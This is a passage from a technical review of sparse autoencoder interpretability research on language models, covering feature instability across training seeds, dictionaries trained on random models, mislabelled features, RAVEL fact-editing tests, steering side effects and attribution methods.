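In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) proposes that the same activations store both the identity of the concepts present, which SAEs recover, and how those concepts combine. For example, "surprise" means joy with "birthday" and anxiety with "diagnosis".

To test this, Claflin trained an SAE on one layer of a language model with 3 billion parameters and then trained a second network to predict the reconstruction error from the feature activations. In simplified form, the prediction is

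$$\hat{\varepsilon} = b + \sum_i f_i\,w_i + g\Big(\sum_{i<j} f_i f_j\,(v_i \odot v_j)\Big)$$

where $w_i$ and $v_i$ are learned vectors for each feature, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $g$ is a small neural network. The last term depends on pairs of features, so it can represent combinations that no sum of separate features can.

If models store extra terms for combinations of features, ordinary ablation is incomplete. Ablating "birthday" subtracts only that feature's decoder direction, so the activation would still contain whatever the model stored for "surprise" and "birthday" together, but without "birthday" itself.

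The second network reduced the reconstruction error by 23%, and training it jointly with the SAE reduced the error by 41.3% compared with an SAE alone. But the linear term supplied 95.5% of the correction in the first experiment. This term adds a fixed vector for each active feature, which an ordinary decoder can also do, so its contribution is not evidence for a non-linear code. With joint training, the linear part alone reduced the distortion of the model's predictions by 50.9%, and the linear and non-linear parts together reduced it by 51.9%, only about one percentage point more. Claflin accepts that a much larger SAE might learn some of these combinations of features.

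The first experiment's baseline is also a problem, because Claflin limited the SAE to its 250 most active features. This gave an error of 0.367, which the second network lowered to 0.281. But the paper reports an error of only 0.136 for the original SAE, so much of the improvement may come from offsetting the error that the limit added.

The most direct evidence comes from an intervention in which Claflin trained another SAE inside the non-linear part and set one of its features to different values. The effect on the model's logits depended on the combination of formality and emotion in the words being scored ($F = 5.06$, $p = 0.027$). Changing the linear part produced no such interaction. Still, the result comes mainly from one feature, chosen from 7,500 for its strong response to the test conditions, and the p-value is modest. Claflin could not work out what the feature represents, because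 the texts that most activated such features contained mostly punctuation and words like "that".

### How many concepts are affected

Many concepts do seem to behave as single directions. Engels and colleagues consider the earlier evidence for such concepts convincing and found few clear exceptions, though they could not tell whether exceptions are rare or their method missed them. Even among the nine examples that Bhalla and colleagues chose to illustrate manifolds, five are lines or otherwise one-dimensional: temperature, age, formality, sentence length and political bias.

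A concept that varies in only one quantity can still follow a curved path. Wurgaft and colleagues found that ages lie on an open curve in Llama's activations. They compared distances between ages in the activations with distances between the corresponding output distributions. The correlation was 0.999 when they measured activation distances along the curve, but only 0.36 when they measured them in a straight line. Steering in one direction might therefore work between neighbouring ages but fail between distant ones. This result comes from simple arithmetic questions and a late layer, where the representation may already resemble the output.

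Curvature is therefore a plausible explanation when a concept has a natural order or cycle, as dates, ages and colours do. Most of the features with reported off-target effects concern concepts with no obvious order, such as coffee, pigeons or gender bias. To show that a curve explains why the pigeon feature produced "American robin", for example, someone would first have to find a curve that runs from the original answer, hummingbird, through robin to pigeon.

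## Features created by the training of the dictionary

Splitting, merging and curvature all distort something the model represents. A more sceptical explanation is that an odd feature reflects the training run, the text or the labelling, and may not correspond to anything the model uses.

Saying that a feature was created by the training of the dictionary could mean three things. The feature may be an accident, in which case retraining the dictionary from another random starting point would produce nothing like it. It may appear every time the dictionary is trained but represent something the model never uses, such as a pattern in the text that the activations happen to preserve. Or the model may use the feature's direction while the label describes it wrongly, as with the Llama feature for "coff" that had a label about coffee. In that case, only the label needs to change.

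A direction that the model never uses can still interfere with directions it does use. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so steering by 100 along an unused direction shifts the reading along each of the others by about 2. Ablating a feature usually changes the activation much less than this kind of steering does.

### Training the same dictionary twice

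SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one layer of a small Pythia model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed. Features have no fixed order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs the two dictionaries' features one-to-one to maximize the average similarity. They did this separately for encoder vectors and decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

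"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compared dictionaries that differed only in the random seed used to initialize them. Two such dictionaries shared only 42% of their features. When nine were trained, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. For Llama 3, two dictionaries with 131,072 features each shared 30%.

The overlap fell when the dictionary had more features or more of them could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. Absorption should become less common with more active features and more common with longer training. If absorption were the main cause of the differences, the overlap would have risen with more active features and fallen with longer training.

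Many of the unshared features looked meaningful. One had a label about abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the label scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where the feature was active. The feature's similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. Shared features had better labels on average, but a good label doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear in another dictionary.

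Changing the seed reveals features that depend on the starting point, but not faults common to every run. The training loss rewards absorption and hedging, so the same absorbed or mixed feature could appear each time. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's researchers that all the original Gemma Scope dictionaries started from the same seed, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between dictionaries trained from different seeds.

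Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on a middle layer of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a match for each feature, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. About 52% of the features were stable, returning in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, returning in at most 5%. Agreement may have been higher than in the earlier comparison because the dictionaries were smaller and the test compared only decoder directions.

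More training did not eliminate unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The design of the SAE made a bigger difference. With a ReLU and an L1 penalty, only 0.3% of features were unstable, but the dictionary explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK dictionary with about the same number of active features.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much unstable features matter by removing random sets of them and comparing the damage with that from removing stable features. They removed four times as many unstable features because these are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing the stable features still did far more harm to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. A large ablation effect is therefore unlikely to come from an unstable feature. The result is weaker evidence about steering,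 which can push a feature far beyond its normal range. Averages over large sets could also hide a few unstable features with strong effects.

Unstable features were also more likely to have labels that mentioned a substring, such as a fragment of a word (38.9%, compared with 11.3% for stable features). Given only the labels, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy. The Llama feature for "coff" would fit the unstable group, but nobody seems to have checked whether it reappears in a second dictionary.

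### Different features for the same space

One reply to these results is that an unstable feature can still describe something real. Several dictionaries may describe the same part of the activation space equally well, and the seed may only determine which one the SAE learns.

Suppose, for example, that a model stores concepts A, B and C in one plane, in directions of length 1 at 0°, 60° and 120°. A and C then add up to exactly B:

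$$(1,\,0) + (-0.5,\,0.87) = (0.5,\,0.87)$$

An activation in this direction could contain B alone or both A and C, and the activation is not enough to tell which. Different dictionaries could therefore divide the plane differently. Steering along B has the same effect as steering along A and C together, whichever dictionary the experimenter uses, so the side effects would come from the model even if the feature never reappeared in another dictionary.

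Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence for this in GPT-2. The unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, about 60% of those available compared with 80%. The space the unstable features occupied in one run also approximated the space they occupied in another well. However, 60% of GPT-2's dimensions is several hundred, and two spaces that large would overlap considerably by chance.

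They then tested the idea on artificial data with 100 concepts in 32 dimensions. Eighty concepts could point in any direction, and the other 20 were confined to a single plane. Features for the 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The estimated position of the plane was still fairly consistent across runs. The test shows that crowding concepts into a small space can make features unstable, but not that crowding explains all the unstable features in a language model. Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved concepts could have the same result, because different sets of features can cover one curve.

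A better dictionary can also start from the stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built new dictionaries from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones. The further training made some of the features less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions help reconstruction.

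### Dictionaries for models that have learned nothing

A feature that returns in every run may still reflect the text and not anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on models with random weights. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

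- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a model with new random weights on the same scale as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start of the model
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so that a word never looked the same twice.

A language model labelled 100 features from each dictionary. The researchers then measured how well another prompt, given only the label, could identify the tokens that activate each feature. For the largest model, the random versions' scores overlapped with the trained version's, but the version with noise scored close to chance. The trained version had a clearer advantage in the smaller models.

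Part of the explanation may be that random weights preserve a good deal of structure. If an activation is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of concepts and the columns of $D$ are their directions, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The concepts are the same and only their directions have changed. A real model also has non-linear steps, but small experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that these steps don't destroy the structure and may even make it sparser. Each token has a fixed embedding, so an SAE can learn a feature for the word "papers" from a model that cannot do anything with that word. Heap and colleagues found such a feature in one of their untrained models.

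Features from random models were mostly active on one token or a few, in both early and late layers. In trained models, features in later layers were active on more varied tokens, and some of these features had accurate labels. The average label score does not show this difference because a feature for a single word is easy to label.

Training the dictionary on a random model removes everything the model learned but keeps the structure of the text and of the network. If a similar feature appears in the random model, learned computation isn't needed to explain why the feature exists or has a good label. The trained model may still use the feature, since the identity of a word matters for predicting the next one. Random models can't show whether it does, because their output is meaningless and there is no sensible behaviour to steer.

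Comparing dictionaries across seeds did distinguish trained models from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a random GPT-2, many labels still scored well, but the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply. This is slightly surprising if the features just represent tokens. One possible reason is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and the dictionaries had only 16,384 features, so each run may have covered different tokens.

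### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and made parts of the SAE random instead. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on a middle layer of the smaller Gemma 2. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder vectors at random values and trained the thresholds and decoder. In a milder version, they allowed the decoder to change but kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

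The table gives average results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 160 active features. The detection column shows the accuracy of a probe that uses only the best feature for a concept, where guessing gives 0.50. The last column shows the score on RAVEL's test of editing facts about cities.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Detection | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
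| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Labels predicted the activations of the fully trained features with 90% accuracy and those of the mildly restricted version with 88%. Even with a random encoder, about 30% of the features scored above 70%. Some features in the restricted dictionaries had labels such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

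Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the restricted dictionaries match the trained ones. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on detection and editing, even with only three seeds for each. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing would therefore score about 0.5, so the 0.55 for a random decoder may represent very little control. In the later Gemma layer, every BatchTopK dictionary, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, which suggests that the test could barely measure anything there.

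The mildly restricted version is also less random than it seems. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that point, far above the 0.02 expected by chance. The researchers calculate that a random start almost certainly lies outside the permitted distance of a given concept, so a close match is very unlikely, but the decoder could still learn a substantial part of the concept's direction. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31, the editing score fell slightly to 0.68.

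Korznikov and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs may also stay close to their random starting points, which would explain why different seeds produce different features. In one JumpReLU run, the dictionary explained 80% of the variance after 5% of the training, compared with 86% at the end, and most decoder directions had hardly moved by then. But the stable features in GPT-2 must have moved a long way. Two directions that begin almost at right angles and move towards the same concept must each reach a cosine of about 0.84 with it to have a cosine of 0.7 with each other. Each can then have a cosine of at most about 0.55 with its own starting point.

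With its decoder frozen, an SAE can still learn when a feature should be active, but not the direction in which the feature pushes the model. Freezing the encoder does the reverse. This may be why the dictionary with a random decoder detected concepts nearly as well as the trained one but was much worse at editing facts. The editing test can't isolate the effect of a single random feature in either version, because it selects and changes many features together.

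The high scores may depend more on the tests than on the dictionaries. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will separate texts about a given concept by chance, and the detection test picks the best one. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of current evaluations, not as a verdict against SAEs. Since a largely random dictionary can pass these tests, passing them doesn't show whether a trained dictionary has found the model's concepts.

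Artificial data give more direct evidence of failure because the true concepts are known. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 independent concepts in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time, and trained dictionaries with the same number of features. When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Yet TopK recovered only 43% of the concepts, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. As with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's mixed features, the dictionaries reconstructed the data well without finding the true concepts. TopK recovered 99.9% when every concept was equally common. Its advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where the restricted versions of TopK again came close to the trained one.

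### Small changes to the input

The features an SAE identifies can also change when the dictionary stays the same. According to Hoang and colleagues, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that tiny input changes designed to mislead an SAE can alter how it represents concepts.

Thresholds are one way this could happen. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 3 and an encoder input of 2.9, so it is inactive. If the encoder vector has length 1, moving the activation by 0.2 along it raises the input to 3.1, and the feature's value jumps from 0 to 3.1. For an activation of length 50, that move is only 0.4% of its length. In a TopK dictionary, an equally small change could replace the weakest of the k active features with another.

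A test of this kind keeps the model and dictionary fixed, so differences between training runs can't explain the result. It doesn't show whether the model's representation changed or only the SAE's encoding of it. A probe trained directly on the activations could help distinguish these cases. If the probe's output and the model's answer stay the same while the reported features change, the encoder is probably at fault. Experimenters who choose a feature because it is active on one prompt should therefore check that it stays active when the wording changes slightly.

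### How labels pass tests they should fail

A stable feature that the model uses can still have a wrong label. Korznikov and colleagues based each label on up to 15 of the texts that most strongly activate the feature. They tested it on 50 texts that activate the feature at various strengths and 50 random texts that do not.

A label can score well on this test and still miss the cases that cause trouble. Suppose a feature is active on the letters "coff", and 45 of the 50 activating texts mention coffee while five mention coffins. The strongest examples might all be about coffee, which would suggest the label "coffee". That label would be right about 45 of the activating texts and probably all the random ones, for a score of 95%. The five errors would be the only sign that steering the feature also affects coffins.

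Random texts are also a weak test of a label's exact wording. For a feature that activates on coffee, the label "hot drinks" would score about as well as "coffee", because few random texts mention tea. Texts about tea that do not activate the feature would show that the broader label is wrong. Without such near misses, a plausible label can pass before anyone has tested it against similar alternatives.

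Some labels are wrong even for a feature's strongest examples. In one of Heap and colleagues' random models, a feature was active on "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in Tony Stark. A language model labelled the feature as representing people or entities with authority over something, apparently attributing a shared meaning to examples that shared only a token.

Such errors are easier to find when researchers sample texts from the whole activation range, especially if they report separate scores for weak, medium and strong activations. A label that fits only the strongest tenth of a feature's activations gets a perfect score on the top examples but fails in 90% of cases across the whole range. Checking the label against the feature's effect still requires an intervention.

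Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, combine the two kinds of evidence. Their labels are the tags that people give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, rather than labels invented by a language model. For each post, they measure the share of tokens on which a feature is active at any strength, and predict a tag when this share is above a threshold. They then match features to tags with an adjusted F1 score that penalises false alarms heavily. For a tag on 1% of posts, each false alarm counts about ten times as much as in the ordinary score, so a feature also active on unrelated posts would make a poor match.

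They discard features with a low output score, the measure from Arad, Mueller and Belinkov's reply to AxBench, and keep the 50 best matches. Finally, they test each label against its feature's effect by steering the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with the feature and having GPT-4o rate how well the answers include the labelled concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen report that features chosen this way steer much better than expected from the AxBench results. The features performed nearly as well as LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights, though prompting was still better. They also found that features selected without the output score had a surprisingly strong effect on the concepts in their labels. Activation evidence may therefore predict effects better than earlier results indicated, provided that the labels are precise.

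The comparison with AxBench is again not quite fair, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts with the best matches. Their method is also limited to concepts that people use as tags. It can find features with reliable labels, but it doesn't explain the features it discards, which may include many with odd effects.

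## Tests of which explanation fits a given feature

Most of these explanations predict the same first symptom, in which steering a feature for one concept brings up another. Telling them apart requires measuring how interventions affect several concepts at once, and making comparisons for which the explanations predict different results.

### Independent control

Two concepts are under independent control if an experimenter can change either one without changing the other. A feature gives independent control of its concept if steering or ablating it changes that concept and no other. Competing values of the same concept are an exception, since increasing positive sentiment, for example, necessarily reduces negative sentiment, and that reduction isn't a side effect.

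A probe cannot show that a feature controls one concept independently of others, because it reads activations without changing them. In the hedging example, a probe on the "A" feature would detect concept A perfectly, but steering that feature would also add B. AxBench's linear probes were likewise good at detecting concepts but poor at steering.

Even perfect probes for two concepts, with directions at right angles, do not settle which explanation fits. A later neuron may respond only when both concepts are present, much like the neurons in the earlier France example. The model would then store the concepts separately but use them together, and only an intervention would reveal this.

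### Moving Paris to Japan

RAVEL tests independent control with facts about cities and other entities. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, describe an intervention that copies part of the model's state from one text to another:

1. Run the model on a text such as "Tokyo is a large city" and record the values of the chosen features at the last token of the city's name.
2. Run it on "Paris is in the country of", give the same features the values recorded for Tokyo, and let the remaining layers finish. If the features carry the country, the answer changes from France to Japan.
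3. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be French, and a question about the continent should still give Europe.

The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target fact takes the other city's value. The Iso score is the share in which the other facts stay the same, averaged over those facts. The overall score is

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}\right)$$

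The new values come from a real text, so each feature stays within its normal range. Out-of-range values therefore can't explain any side effects, although the combination of old and new values may still be unusual.

Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama 2 7B. A dictionary of 16,384 features scored 48.6% on new entities and 46.8% on new prompt wordings, slightly below the score of about 50% for an edit that changes nothing. However, they chose the features with a linear classifier, which favours features that detect a fact over features that control it. They also decoded the edited features without adding back the reconstruction error.

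The best method was a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that learns which directions to exchange by training on the answers the edited model should give. This version also trains on the facts that should stay the same. It scored 60.1% and 65.6%.

Some pairs of facts were hard to separate with every supervised method. Changing a city's country tended to change its language, and latitude and longitude were also hard to separate, though language and continent could be separated. Huang and colleagues found the same difficult pairs with five methods that did not use an SAE, so at least part of the entanglement in these pairs is probably in the model. A supervised method can therefore serve as a control. If it separates two concepts that the SAE's features do not, the dictionary is the most likely cause.

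### Choosing features with a learned mask

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, replaced the classifier with a mask that they trained on the effects of the exchange. Each feature gets a number $m_i$, and its value after the exchange is

$$f_i = \left(1 - \sigma(m_i/T)\right) f_i^{\text{Paris}} + \sigma(m_i/T)\, f_i^{\text{Tokyo}}$$

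The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the numbers until the model gives the desired answers to both the question whose answer should change and the one whose answer should not. Lowering $T$ during training pushes each weight towards 0 or 1, so the final mask either exchanges a feature or leaves it unchanged.

The test used public dictionaries and 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 predicted correctly. The table gives results, in percent, for edits to the country at layer 1. The two end-to-end dictionaries were trained with a loss that also rewards keeping the model's predictions unchanged.

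| What the mask selects from | Country changed | Continent kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 |
| OpenAI's TopK dictionary | 95 | 51 | 73 |
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 |
| End-to-end dictionary that also matches later layers | 86 | 33 | 59 |
| End-to-end dictionary | 84 | 24 | 54 |
| Ordinary ReLU dictionary | 49 | 36 | 43 |

Exchanging OpenAI's features changed the country almost every time but also changed the continent in about half the cases, much as exchanging neurons did. The DAS result suggests that the model's activations allow a cleaner edit. Poor reconstruction explains part of the ReLU dictionary's result. Even with no features exchanged, its reconstruction cut the model's accuracy on these facts to 56%, compared with 95% for OpenAI's. The test is small, and the same cities appeared in training and evaluation.

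Later work has applied such masks to larger models. In Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark, RAVEL scores rose as more features were allowed to be active, even beyond 400 per token. They suggest that a tight limit forces several concepts into each active feature, which would fit the mixing Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in artificial data.

Chanin scored one Gemma Scope dictionary of about 65,000 features five times. Its average score was 0.706 overall and 0.676 on Cause, which implies about 0.74 for leaving other facts unchanged. The overall score hardly varied between runs, but Cause scores from two single runs would have to differ by about 0.075 for the difference to mean much.

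A dictionary that preserves the model's predictions doesn't necessarily allow separate control. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports notably lower RAVEL scores for end-to-end dictionaries, even though they preserved predictions about as well as other dictionaries did. A short additional training run raised the scores of ReLU dictionaries but lowered those of TopK ones. These figures can't show progress since 2024, because they come from tests that used different models, facts and masks.

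A good score also doesn't validate any single feature, because the mask can select thousands of features. In Hoang and colleagues' study, the mask for the country a city is in selected 2,828 features from the TopK dictionary and 3,654 from the Matryoshka one. To test one suspicious feature, an experimenter would have to exchange that feature alone.

### Separate features with shared effects

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that look separate can be changed separately. They wrote a grammar that generates sentences with four known concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, in the present tense, positive and about science.

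The grammar let them control how often two values occur together. In the main experiment, they varied the correlation between positive sentiment and science in the dictionary's training sentences from 0 to 1. The language model and the test sentences, in which the concepts were uncorrelated, stayed the same. Any change in the features therefore came from the dictionary's training data.

The study compared ReLU, TopK and SpaDE dictionaries with sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the differences between pairs of activations. It also included public SAEs trained on ordinary text, a random SAE, single neurons and supervised probes. It used two models, Pythia-70M and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

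In detection tests, the features looked well separated. Most were related to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Probes generally needed ten or more features before their performance levelled off. Supervised probes detected the concepts best. For most methods, including the supervised probes, performance fell once the correlation in the training data exceeded 0.5.

To choose a feature for steering, the researchers estimated how much each one contributed to a probe's output in the model's final layer. They then set the best feature for each concept value to five times its maximum and kept the reconstruction error. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the resulting change in the log-probability of value $j$ when they steer the feature for value $i$, the selectivity of that feature is

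$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j} |\Delta_{ij}|}$$

where the sum covers only the values of other concepts. The table shows the average for each design, with the most selective feature in brackets.

| Design | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.25 (1.16) | 0.25 (1.06) |
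| TopK | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.30 (0.61) | 0.25 (1.21) | 0.32 (1.01) |
| Sparse shift | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.62 (2.74) | 0.30 (0.75) | 0.25 (0.98) |

An average of 0.25 means the side effects together were roughly four times as large as the intended effect. Each feature could affect between seven and nine values of other concepts, so a typical side effect was about half the size of the intended one. Mueller and colleagues call the best individual scores high, but even at a score of 1, the side effects together are as large as the intended effect. Scores for two-valued concepts are somewhat too low, because one shift in tense changes the probabilities of both present and past.

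A related measure, independence, compares the effect of a concept's own feature with the effects of other concepts' features. It also averaged only between 0.21 and 0.42. Probes for the final layer performed at chance on concepts other than their own, so the probes are unlikely to have caused the entanglement.

Raising the correlation between concepts in the training sentences did not generally make steering less selective. This counts against hedging as the main cause, since hedging predicts that a feature absorbs more of a second concept as the two concepts become more correlated. When the researchers correlated past tense with passive voice instead, they again found widespread side effects.

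The strong push could have caused some of them, because five times the maximum is far outside the normal range. The study also lacks a comparison with random directions of equal length. The ReLU dictionaries are not representative of ordinary SAEs, because about half of their features were active at once, but the much sparser TopK dictionaries did no better.

Mueller and colleagues then steered two features together. They call features disjoint if the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects:

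$$\Delta(i \text{ and } j) = \Delta(i) + \Delta(j)$$

The sums predicted the combined effects with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 in nearly every case and never below 0.93. The researchers conclude that the features act on separate subspaces even though they affect the same concepts.

Additive effects are weaker evidence than this suggests. If a probe's output is $w \cdot x$, adding $\alpha d_i + \beta d_j$ to $x$ changes the output by $\alpha\, w \cdot d_i + \beta\, w \cdot d_j$, so the effects add up exactly even if $d_i$ and $d_j$ overlap heavily. The result does show that the two interventions barely interacted, so an experimenter who knows how much a science feature raises positive sentiment could try to cancel the rise by steering a second feature by a calculated amount.

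### Following an effect through the model

The next question is how a side effect reaches the output. Attribution gives a quick estimate of each feature's contribution to an output $y$, such as the logit of "tiger":

$$a_i = f_i\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial f_i}$$

The derivative measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the feature. Multiplying it by the feature's activation estimates how much the output would fall if the feature were set to zero. The same formula works with a later feature in place of the output, so an experimenter can trace a path from the "lion" feature through a later "big cat" feature to the logit of "tiger".

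The reconstruction error has to be part of this calculation. If $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation $x$, then

$$g \cdot x = g \cdot b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\,(g \cdot d_i) + g \cdot \varepsilon$$

If the whole sum is 5 and the error contributes 2, a diagram that shows only features omits 40% of the estimated influence. Effects can also be missed at any later dictionary. If steering changes part of the activation that a later dictionary cannot rebuild, the effect passes through that dictionary's error and does not appear in any later feature.

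Attribution also relies on small changes. A later neuron that is below its threshold has a derivative of 0 and appears irrelevant, even if strong steering would activate it. An attribution estimate made at the feature's normal strength can therefore miss the path responsible for a steering effect.

To confirm a suspected path, the experimenter can steer the first feature while holding a later one at its unsteered value. If the side effect disappears, it depends on that later feature. If half of it remains, that half comes through another route.

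Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, describe a steering vector by the features that it changes in the model's writing. They steer Gemma 2, collect 896 short continuations and run these texts back through the model as far as the SAE's layer. The effect vector is the average feature activation on these texts minus the average on unsteered texts:

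$$y = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}[f(x)]$$

In one example, steering with a feature that is active on months made the model write the digits of years. The feature was active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next. The effect looked odd only because the label "months" left out this context. Similarly, steering with a feature active on "say" increased the activation of one that is active on "hello".

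The researchers then trained a linear model on 50,000 steering vectors to predict these effects, and used it to find vectors that raise one chosen feature with few other changes. They evaluated steering on nine topics by multiplying a topic score by a coherence score. At the best strengths, their vectors averaged 0.36, compared with 0.13 for the SAE's own decoder directions and 0.22 for differences in mean activations. For London, the new vector scored 0.54 and the decoder direction 0.006, so the language model could write about London, but the feature's decoder direction was a poor way to make it do so.

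This method measures effects in text, so it doesn't trace them through the layers. One changed word can also alter everything the model writes after it, which makes the first effect hard to separate from its consequences. The most strongly affected feature in the month example had no clear meaning and was active on 45% of tokens. The same dictionary also supplies the descriptions, so any absorbed or mislabelled features would distort them.

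### A path the model does not normally use

Makelov and colleagues warn that exchanging part of an activation can switch on a path that the model does not normally use. For example, an activation might have two directions, $u$ and $w$, at right angles. The amount of $u$ differs between Paris and Tokyo, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use $w$, but its amount is the same for both cities.

Let the Paris activation be $(0, 0)$ and the Tokyo activation $(2, 0)$, and suppose that an experimenter exchanges only the amount along $v = (u+w)/\sqrt{2}$. This amount is 0 for Paris and $\sqrt{2}$ for Tokyo, so the new activation is

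$$(0,0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (1,\,1)$$

The amount of $w$ has risen from 0 to 1, which may change the answer to Japan, even though this amount is normally 0 for both cities. Exchanging the whole activation would give $(2, 0)$ and leave the answer unchanged. The direction $v$ picks up the difference between the cities from $u$ and affects the answer through $w$, but the model never connects $u$ and $w$.

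Ablation doesn't expose the problem, because removing the component along $v$ from the Tokyo activation gives $(1, -1)$, which also changes $w$. A better test is to exchange $u$ and $w$ separately, or to check whether the suspected path is active on ordinary texts. DAS is vulnerable to this problem because it searches for any direction that produces the desired answers, so a high DAS score may overstate how separately the model stores two facts. An SAE decoder direction that mixes $u$ and $w$ would cause the same error, even though SAE training doesn't select features for their effects.

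### A lion feature that produces tigers

In an invented example, a feature has the label "lions". When an experimenter steers it on the prompt "The biggest animal in the zoo was a", the model answers "tiger" instead of "elephant". The tests would be the same for a real feature. The first tests are easy ones that check for explanations other than a fault in the dictionary.

**Held-out label check.** The experimenter collects texts that were not used to write the label, sampling across the feature's full activation range. Some should mention lions, and others should mention similar animals, such as tigers, leopards or house cats. If the feature activates strongly on tigers, it may represent big cats, in which case the answer is not surprising.

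**Range of strengths.** The next step is to record logits at several steering strengths, including values the feature takes on real lion texts. Suppose the logits for elephant, tiger and lion start at 5, 4.5 and 3, and each unit of steering adds 1.41 to lion and 0.71 to tiger. At a strength of 1, tiger leads because it started higher than lion, as soccer did in the tennis example. Lion leads above about 2.1.

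The result depends on the comparison token. If the feature raises every big-cat token except "lion" equally, the gap between "tiger" and "leopard" stays constant, which would look like competition between tokens. But the gap between "tiger" and "elephant" grows, so the feature does promote "tiger".

One test is to steer the model with random vectors of the same length as the feature's steering vector. If many of them also produce "tiger", the prompt was probably already close to producing that answer. Random vectors may be too weak a control, because later layers could respond more strongly to directions that occur in real activations, so steering with unrelated features at the same length is a useful second comparison.

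**Ablation.** The experimenter sets the feature to zero on ordinary lion texts and keeps the reconstruction error. If the logit of "lion" falls, that indicates the feature affects the output at normal strength. If "tiger" also falls relative to "elephant", the link between "lion" and "tiger" does not depend on extreme steering.

**Overlap.** The experimenter compares the feature's decoder direction with directions for lions, tigers and big cats obtained without the SAE, for example from sentences that differ only in the animal. Suppose the model has separate directions $g$ for big cats, $l$ for lions and $t$ for tigers, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other, and the feature's direction is $(g+l)/\sqrt{2}$. If the experimenter removes $g$ and steers again, tiger stays at 4.5 at every strength, while lion overtakes elephant just below a strength of 3.

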